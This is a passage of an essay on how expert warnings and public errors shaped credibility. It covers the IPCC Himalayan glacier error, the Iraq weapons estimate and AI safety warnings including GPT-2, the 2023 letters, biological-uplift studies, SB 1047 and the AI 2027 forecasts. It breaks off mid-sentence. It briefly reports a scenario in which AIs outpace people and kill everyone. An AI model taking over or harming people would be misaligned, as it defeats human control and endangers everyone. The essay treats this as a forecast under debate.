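Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, mainly because they dispute how much soot burning cities would make and how high it would rise. Climate modellers found in 2007 that the arsenals of the time could still cause a nuclear winter, and that it would last much longer than the early studies had suggested. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan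 and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet much. Only the Kuwait forecast was clearly a false alarm, but the original warning remains unsettled.

### Why the costs differed

| Warning | Who bore the cost | How the warners could revise it | Who spoke | Could people see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly the biologists themselves | Guidelines with a procedure for amendment | Leading researchers, for the National Academy | Yes, in their own laboratories |
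| Swine flu | Taxpayers and the people vaccinated | No review points agreed in advance | The president, in an election year | Yes, within one winter |
| Year 2000 | Owners of the computers | Testing before the deadline | Governments, companies and many engineers | Yes, but the repairs make it hard to interpret |
| Nuclear winter | Almost nobody, since no government acted on it at once | New scientific papers | Five scientists, above all Sagan | No, apart from the Kuwait forecast |

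Four cases that differ in this many ways are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The two most similar are recombinant DNA and swine flu. Both warnings concerned a new microbe with a small and unmeasured chance of causing an epidemic, and both led to federal action in 1976 by agencies of the same department. The biologists' caution delayed their own experiments, which made it easier to believe that they meant well, and they could end it at any time. The CDC asked millions of healthy people to accept an injection that could not be undone. Precautions like the biologists', such as a pause in one's own work or OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

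Who spoke probably mattered less than how firmly he was committed. Sagan and Ford both made a technical judgement look political, but Sagan could change his mind in a book. Ford had promised vaccine for "every man, woman, and child", and his only condition was that a pandemic was possible. As long as his advisers told him that it still was, with unknown probability, he had no grounds for stopping. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have ordered the vaccine at once and tied its use to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

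Waiting for a trigger risks delay, because vaccinating a country takes time, though some of the sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done it within two months of a new outbreak. Waiting would also have exposed Sencer to a different kind of blame. Before the decision, a senior colleague told him that if a deadly pandemic came while the vaccine was still in storage, people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator", and the public would hear that as "they did nothing".

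## Inquiry and reform after a public error: the IPCC and the Iraq weapons estimate

David Sencer lost his post after the swine flu programme, but the CDC went on advising presidents about epidemics. Governments rarely abolish a permanent expert body over one mistake, because they still need its advice. More often they order an inquiry, and the body changes its rules and hopes to regain public trust. Two bodies went through this after errors in the 2000s. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported, in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which helped to justify a war.

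### How 2350 became 2035

More than a thousand unpaid scientists review the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. 194 governments elect its leaders and approve its summaries line by line. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007.

The glacier error began with a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine Down to Earth printed his sentence with the date 2035, in an article about the Himalayas. The article also cited a study by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain for a forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would probably be gone by 2035, but his unpublished report contains no such date. New Scientist repeated the forecast that year after interviewing Hasnain, the conservation group WWF took it from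 New Scientist in 2005, and the IPCC's chapter on Asia cited WWF.

Yale Climate Connections (2010) showed that the IPCC had probably copied the magazine instead. The two texts have almost identical wording and the same arithmetic mistake. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or 23 metres a year, but both divided by 21 and got 135. WWF had the right figure. Perhaps somebody pasted notes from the magazine into a draft, and somebody else added the WWF reference when a reviewer asked for sources.

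A careful reader could have caught the error without knowing any glaciology. The IPCC wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, then in the next sentence that 100,000 square kilometres of them would be left. They cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. Cogley (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that to disappear by 2035 they would have to melt 25 times faster after 1999 than they had between 1960 and 1999.

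Some readers noticed problems with the claim that Himalayan glaciers would be gone by 2035. The second draft of the chapter drew 526 comments from experts and 145 from governments. One reviewer, David Saltz, wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Another reviewer pointed to research showing that some western Himalayan glaciers were growing, and the authors answered that they couldn't get hold of it. India's government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, and the authors cut it there but kept it in the chapter. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist working on another volume of the same assessment, says he warned the IPCC in 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035 IPCC mistaken* reports that Hasnain had noticed the wrong date years earlier but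 didn't ask for a correction because it hadn't appeared in a scientific journal.

### Ten weeks of denial

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a study by the glaciologist V. K. Raina that found no sign of such rapid melting. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called it "voodoo science". Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, "outright rejected" the criticism (Oneindia, 2010). On 5 December the BBC reported Cogley's suspicion that someone had misread 2350, and the authors denied that too. Raina's study did have faults, including a conjecture that today's glaciers are responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago, which Cogley thought just as mistaken. Pachauri could have disputed that conjecture and still checked the IPCC's date.

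British newspapers began covering the story in mid-January 2010. Pachauri then said at a conference, "let's say we slipped up on one number", and added that he had never used the 2035 figure in his talks, according to Science News' *IPCC relied on unvetted Himalaya melt figure*. Cogley's letter in Science lists Pachauri among those who had recently repeated the claim.

The IPCC's (2010) statement of regret, issued on 20 January, first defends a separate, general conclusion about glaciers and water supply as "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". It then expresses regret for the "poorly substantiated estimates" in one paragraph of its report. It doesn't mention the year 2035, give a better estimate or acknowledge the people who had found the mistake. Two weeks later Pachauri told the Guardian, in an interview republished by Common Dreams (2010), that a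 personal apology would be "populist".

India's government responded on 4 February, when the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, announced an Indian institute for Himalayan glaciology and a national network to assess climate damage. He said the government would not rely on "climate evangelists" such as Pachauri. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* (2010) also reported signs that the ministry would stop funding the IPCC. India's response is the clearest documented loss of the IPCC's policy influence in the affair.

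Few people outside India had a stake in that quarrel, but the error also came to light at a bad time for climate scientists. In November 2009, just before the UN climate talks in Copenhagen, somebody had published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics read them as evidence that scientists had manipulated or hidden data. Hulme, a professor at the same university, argued that the emails had made journalists less deferential, and that Pachauri's haughtiness helped to explain why a rather minor mistake got so much news coverage. Critics then searched the rest of the report for errors, but a year later Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011) counted the glacier claim as the only substantial one they had found.

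### The inquiries into the emails

Three British inquiries examined the affair within eight months. A House of Commons committee found no wrongdoing by Phil Jones, the head of the research unit, but criticised the university for tolerating a "culture of withholding information". It also asked climate scientists to publish their raw data and detailed methods. A panel under Lord Oxburgh reviewed the unit's papers. The third and longest, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were "not in doubt", but that they had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" (Associated Press, 2010).

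Critics of climate science rejected these verdicts. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a sceptical campaign group, argued that the inquiries were hurried and their members poorly chosen. He also objected that the research unit had been allowed to suggest which of its papers the Oxburgh panel should read. The university had set up two of the three inquiries, so his doubts about their independence had some merit, though they don't show that the conclusions were wrong.

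### The InterAcademy review

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, took evidence from more than 400 people and reported at the end of August. It didn't reassess the climate science. The IPCC had kept every reviewer's comment and the authors' replies, so the committee could trace the failure line by line. It blamed the authors for ignoring good comments, and it blamed the review editors, whose job was to supervise the authors, for letting it happen.

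The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) also found that, beyond the glacier claim, the same volume attached "high confidence" to statements with little evidence, some of them too vague to refute. The committee called the process successful overall but criticised the IPCC's "slow and inadequate" responses to reports of errors and warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility".

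Governments adopted much of this advice at Abu Dhabi in May 2011 (IPCC, 2011). They agreed to put drafts, review comments and replies online once a report was final. They ruled out blogs and broadcasts as sources, and generally ruled out newspapers and magazines. Leaders would normally serve one term. The panel also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that defines a conflict as a chance of direct material gain, so strong opinions alone don't count. But governments kept an appointed head of the secretariat instead of the elected director the committee had wanted. The committee had also recommended including independent outsiders on the new executive committee, but governments did not do so. IISD (2011), which reports on environmental negotiations, recorded most of these decisions.

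The most useful reform for anyone who makes capability claims is the IPCC's procedure for handling alleged errors. Anyone can report one. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to act, and if they can't agree, at least three experts who didn't write the original text evaluate it. The IPCC posts corrections on its website and replies to the person who reported the error. The procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so a finding that later research overturns doesn't count. This is a more exact standard than Pachauri's critics and defenders had used when they argued as if any wrong statement were either a scandal or trivial.

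### Which people lost trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compares national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in global warming, concern about it and trust in scientists had all fallen, and the Climategate emails had a significant effect. But the loss of trust was concentrated among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The paper also considers the recession, a new president and Congress, less news coverage and an unusual winter as possible causes of the decline, but two surveys can't separate the effects of all of these.

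Most Americans hardly noticed the scandal. In June 2010 about a third remembered hearing of it, and 71% of those couldn't recall any details, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. That means only about one American in ten could recall any details. The same page wrongly gives 2050 as the correct date for the glaciers. The emails may have mattered more among people who pass climate news on to others. Maibach (2011) found that they had weakened belief in global warming, and possibly trust in climate scientists, among American television weather forecasters.

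Democrats still trust climate scientists much more than Republicans do, even though memory of the emails has faded. The 68-country survey of 2022 and 2023 found that people trusted climate scientists only slightly less than scientists in general. The events of 2009 and 2010 could explain that small gap, but it could equally exist because climate scientists' findings, unlike most in astronomy, imply costs for voters and companies.

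Governments, who had the most reason to care about the IPCC's accuracy, kept using its work. In December 2010 they agreed at Cancún to aim for less than two degrees of warming, citing the same 2007 assessment that contained the glacier claim. At Paris in 2015 they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 degrees. They may have kept relying on the IPCC because its main findings were sound and the reviews left them intact, but also because it belongs to them and no other body could have replaced it.

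### What the Iraq estimate claimed

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of all the American intelligence agencies. They produced the one on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks and delivered it in October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators searched Iraq for more than a year.

| Confidence stated in 2002 | Judgement | What investigators found |
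|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | No stockpiles, only old shells from before 1991 |
| High | Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme, and expanding some of its weapons programmes | The nuclear programme had ended in 1991 |
| Moderate | Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | It had no active programme to produce one |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda | He had none to use or share |

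The estimate was more cautious in places than its reputation suggests. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes the agencies' admission that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the Iraqi programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy thought that some aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for parts of uranium centrifuges, were probably meant for rockets. But the public version omitted the dissents and many of the qualifications. The agencies had stated low confidence in their judgements about Saddam's intentions, but the judgements that failed were those about his weapons, in which they had stated high confidence.

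### What the commission found

President Bush appointed a commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb in February 2004. The commission reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons (WMD Commission 2005). It said this was mainly because the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

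Assumptions are especially dangerous when analysts build new judgements on old ones without accounting for the earlier uncertainty. If a conclusion requires four independent assumptions, each 85% likely, the chance that all four hold is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, yet each analyst may feel sure of their own step. Analysts could also mistake one source for several. Almost all the information about mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not questioned before the war. He later admitted that he had made it up.

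Analysts had also reversed the burden of proof, assuming that Iraq had weapons unless there was evidence that it had none. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. If Iraq has them, an inspector who visits a suspected site has a 70% chance of finding nothing, and if it doesn't, the inspector is certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, five independent visits that find nothing should lower the analyst's confidence to 60%, and ten should lower it to 20%. But if the analyst believes Iraq conceals weapons so well that an empty site is equally likely whether or not it has them, their confidence stays at 90% however many empty sites the inspectors visit. UN inspectors searched several hundred sites in the months before the invasion and found no stockpiles.

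The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and wrote that they had told the president what they believed. But it criticised the president's daily briefings for overstating the case through "attention-grabbing headlines" and repetition of doubtful data. Silberman said that the commission had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* noted that some people were bound to question the commission's conclusions because the president had appointed it. However, the commission made the agencies look worse than it had to by acknowledging that American knowledge of the weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea was not much better than its knowledge of Iraq's.

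### New standards and an early test

The White House accepted 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations. Congress had already made the largest reform in December 2004, when it created a Director of National Intelligence, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2007 the new director's office issued standards that require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain any change from earlier judgements. A 2015 revision added a numerical scale for words such as "likely".

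An estimate on Iran publicly tested these habits in late 2007. The agencies first defined their terms, then reversed their 2005 judgement and stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Critics accused them of overcompensating for Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reached a broadly similar conclusion, that Iran's coordinated work on weapons had stopped at the end of 2003, though some activities went on for several years. The agencies could still constrain a president five years after their failure on Iraq, as Bush acknowledged when he wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

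### Syria and Ukraine

The damage to credibility was easier to see among allies. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the principle of military action by 285 votes to 272. Prime Minister David Cameron had told the House that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. Syria admitted within weeks that it had chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes.

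Some Members of Parliament gave other reasons for voting no. They doubted that air strikes would help, wanted UN inspectors to finish first, or remembered how long the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had lasted. A member could fully accept the intelligence and still oppose the strikes. The vote therefore shows how much the Iraq war had hurt Cameron's case, but it does not show how much of the damage came from the wrong estimate rather than the war itself.

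In late 2021 and early 2022, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine and published unusually detailed information on its troop numbers and plans. France and Germany doubted the warnings. At the UN Security Council on 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged that people were recalling earlier intelligence that had proved wrong, and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". Russia invaded a week later. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March that his services had thought the conquest would cost Russia too much. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

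Iraq was therefore only part of the reason for the doubts. The French had used an ordinary argument about costs, which Russia ignored. Britain had made the same mistake about Iraq as the United States, but it backed the warnings, probably because it saw more of the intelligence behind them. France and Germany had opposed the invasion of Iraq, so their memories of the bad estimate can't be separated from their memories of having been right about the war.

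The agencies correctly judged what Russia intended but misjudged what its army could do. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it never did. In the spring, senators asked the agencies to review why they had overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainians, having overrated the Afghan army a year earlier. Learning to be careful about hidden weapons had not necessarily made analysts better at judging how well soldiers would fight.

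### Judging the remedies

Neither body admitted its error quickly, so the two cases can't show how much a quick admission would have helped. They do show that denial did further damage. The IPCC refused for ten weeks to admit its mistake, which gave journalists a second story, about arrogance, that was easier to tell than the first. Similarly, in the experiments on admitting error, researchers who insisted that they had no doubts lost the most credibility.

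The outside inquiries convinced some people, but those who already distrusted the institutions judged each inquiry only by who had appointed it, whether that was a university, a president or the IPCC's own chairman. Inquiries seem to help most when officials want to keep using a body and need a reason they can defend in public. The InterAcademy review gave governments such a reason, and the commission's severity probably did the same for Congress. Both inquiries also produced an exact diagnosis. The IPCC had made this possible in its own case by keeping its reviewers' comments. The intelligence agencies had no equivalent public record, so outsiders had to trust the commission's reading of thousands of classified documents.

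It is harder to credit the new rules with restoring trust, since hardly anyone outside the two fields knows they exist. No error as notorious as the 2035 claim has emerged from the IPCC's later assessments. That could be due to the new procedures, greater care after the humiliation, or luck, since the 2007 assessment had only one such error.

The best-supported way to regain credibility is to make accurate predictions later. In January 2022, some European governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. By March they were relying on American intelligence, with no new inquiry or rule in between. Winning them over took a public, specific and dated prediction that came true within weeks, and the agencies' chance to make one came almost twenty years after the Iraq estimate. Climate scientists rarely get such a chance, because most of their forecasts take decades to test.

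Politicians can reject experts' judgments even when the experts have a good record. In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that the intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon, much as they had judged in 2007. In June President Trump said that they were wrong, and American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites two days later.

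## AI safety researchers and their warnings

AI safety researchers focus mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. They work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. They have no equivalent of climate science's IPCC, which can issue corrections, so when one of them is wrong, outsiders have to decide for themselves whether the mistake reflects on one person or the whole field.

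### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI usually published its models, but this time it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead of the full model's 1.5 billion. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Journalists turned this into headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release", and several machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

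OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version.

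The warning about GPT-2 itself was a mild false alarm. It brought OpenAI some ridicule and delayed other researchers by less than nine months. But the practice of holding models back continued. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface that it controlled, and the leading companies later began routinely testing models for dangerous uses before release. They also had a commercial reason to hold models back, since it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download.

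### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company, but no laboratory paused. This was a political failure, and it is little evidence of how well the signatories judged the technology, because the letter consisted mostly of questions about where AI was heading and gave no date by which anything would go wrong.

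The extinction statement followed in May, a single sentence that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, again with no date or probability. The hundreds of signatories included Bill Gates, the musician Grimes and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Governments acted within months. In October President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

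The statement was probably not the main cause of this. Millions of people had been trying ChatGPT since the previous November, and legislators would have wanted advice about it anyway. But the company heads' signatures gave the warning weight, because people rarely say their own product could cause extinction. The signatures also led critics to a lasting suspicion that the warning was a form of advertising.

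### Biological weapons

AI safety researchers made their most specific near-term claims about biology. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems could supply the missing knowledge for a large biological attack within two to three years. A month earlier, researchers at MIT had described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic and explained in outline how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots had added.

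Two studies with comparison groups came out in January 2024. The research organisation RAND had teams plan imaginary attacks, some using the internet alone and others also using a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anyone who had spoken in 2023 as if that year's chatbots were already dangerous had exaggerated.

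Evidence from the next two years gave more support to Amodei's version of the claim. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice build a weapon, and OpenAI followed in July.

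Knowing the answers is different from being able to do the work. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI help slightly reducing success or more than doubling it. The models have improved since the trial.

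No large biological attack has occurred, but this is weak evidence that the 2023 warning was wrong, because companies had since added safeguards and such attacks were always rare. The warning looks premature about the models of the time and at least partly right about those released two years later. An official who heard only that "AI can help terrorists make a pandemic" would have had trouble telling whether the claim was about current or future models.

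### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which AI safety advocates helped write. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. They could have been taken to court if they neglected these duties and a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

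The bill's threshold used computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model could be, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in one year takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and is no longer covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it applied only to the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a strong model trained with roughly a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computation. The bill's defenders could reply that it let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027 and that a high threshold spared small companies.

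Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and did not accuse the bill's supporters of raising a false alarm. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who speak out. Like the earlier bill, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

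### AI 2027

Unlike the letters, *AI 2027* was full of dates. It came out in April 2025 from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before. Kokotajlo was known for a 2021 blog post that had described much of the next four years correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the scenario's co-authors, lists errors in the 2021 post. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to limit chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive.

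In the new scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they program well enough to speed up AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. By early 2028 they are far more intelligent than people. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030.

*AI 2027* depicted an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, sooner than its authors thought likely. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw an even chance of it happening, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". One co-author suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI 2027* also observed that almost nobody associated with the project expected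 things to go so quickly.

Readers can easily mistake a forecast's most likely year for its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 50% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster sees an 82% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, defended its detailed story on the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague account is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to work with even if it is improbable.

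For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland had been publishing their median forecasts of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) later collected them.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
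| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland at first suspected that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He gave up this suspicion in stages, starting in 2022, when AI scores on MATH and MMLU far exceeded his forecasts. His dates then moved by 29 years over four years, a much larger revision than the one that made the news.

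In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and published the spreadsheet. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew about as fast as in a typical run of their model, but more slowly than on the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error. Depending on how they combined the items, they estimated that progress was moving at 58% to 84% of the scenario's pace, and they put the most weight on the lower figures.

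Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grade to correct their forecast. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research between roughly 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between 2.7 and 4.2 years after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. They had a conflict of interest in grading their own work, but the predictions were specific enough for someone else to repeat the exercise.

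Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimate of how long the task length takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, because new models had kept up the fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Readers can't check that judgment against data as they can the change in doubling time.

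The November update was the most dramatic. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, and on 5 November it estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many tests. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. By that estimate, AI's own contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

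times the historical pace. This put reality five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave chances of between 35% and 65% that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to so large an acceleration by November. Like the participants in the earlier forecasting tournaments, the forecasters whom critics considered alarmist had been too slow.

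The new forecast depends heavily on METR's two estimates. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR's figure of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution would be between 1.1 and 2.5. The public version of METR's report also leaves out the specific evidence for one important step, the conclusion that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

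### Honest revision or failed forecast

Newspapers treated the later dates published in winter 2025–26 as a retreat. A Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline and that fully autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s instead of 2027. The AI Futures Project replied that this compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median. By its figures, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. But the team admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It had titled its scenario *AI 2027*, and most readers took the title as the forecast.

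Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, was harsher. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it appeared, and he took the later dates as proof that national policy rested on a myth. According to Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Officials' reactions mattered because Vice President JD Vance had appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gave a friendlier account of the same revision and showed how widely known Kokotajlo had become.

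The project gave its April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which reads like an answer to these headlines. After the November update, the criticism came from the project's own side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but thought people paying attention should have made most of the change months earlier. He also feared that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that replaces human researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

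Readers judged the revisions mostly by whether the new date suited them. People who thought the scenario absurd took later dates as an admission of error, while those who already expected fast progress saw earlier dates as overdue. Almost nobody praised the practice of revising. It still had one benefit, because anyone can look up the old medians and see that the January headlines overstated the change. The headlines did not stop Kokotajlo from being heard in Washington. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's publications list.

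Like the Imperial College projections for Covid-19, the forecast for 2027 may lead people to prevent what it describes. The forecasters are asking companies and governments to slow AI development substantially, but the forecast assumes they won't.

### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He objected that their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the safety work fake.

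Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Tens of millions of people saw the reply. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, as saying that concern tended to rise with seniority.

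People in the field already knew all this and had been comparing such numbers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of outsiders had just found out. The warning became much more influential that week, although no forecast had come true.

Critics attacked it from several directions:

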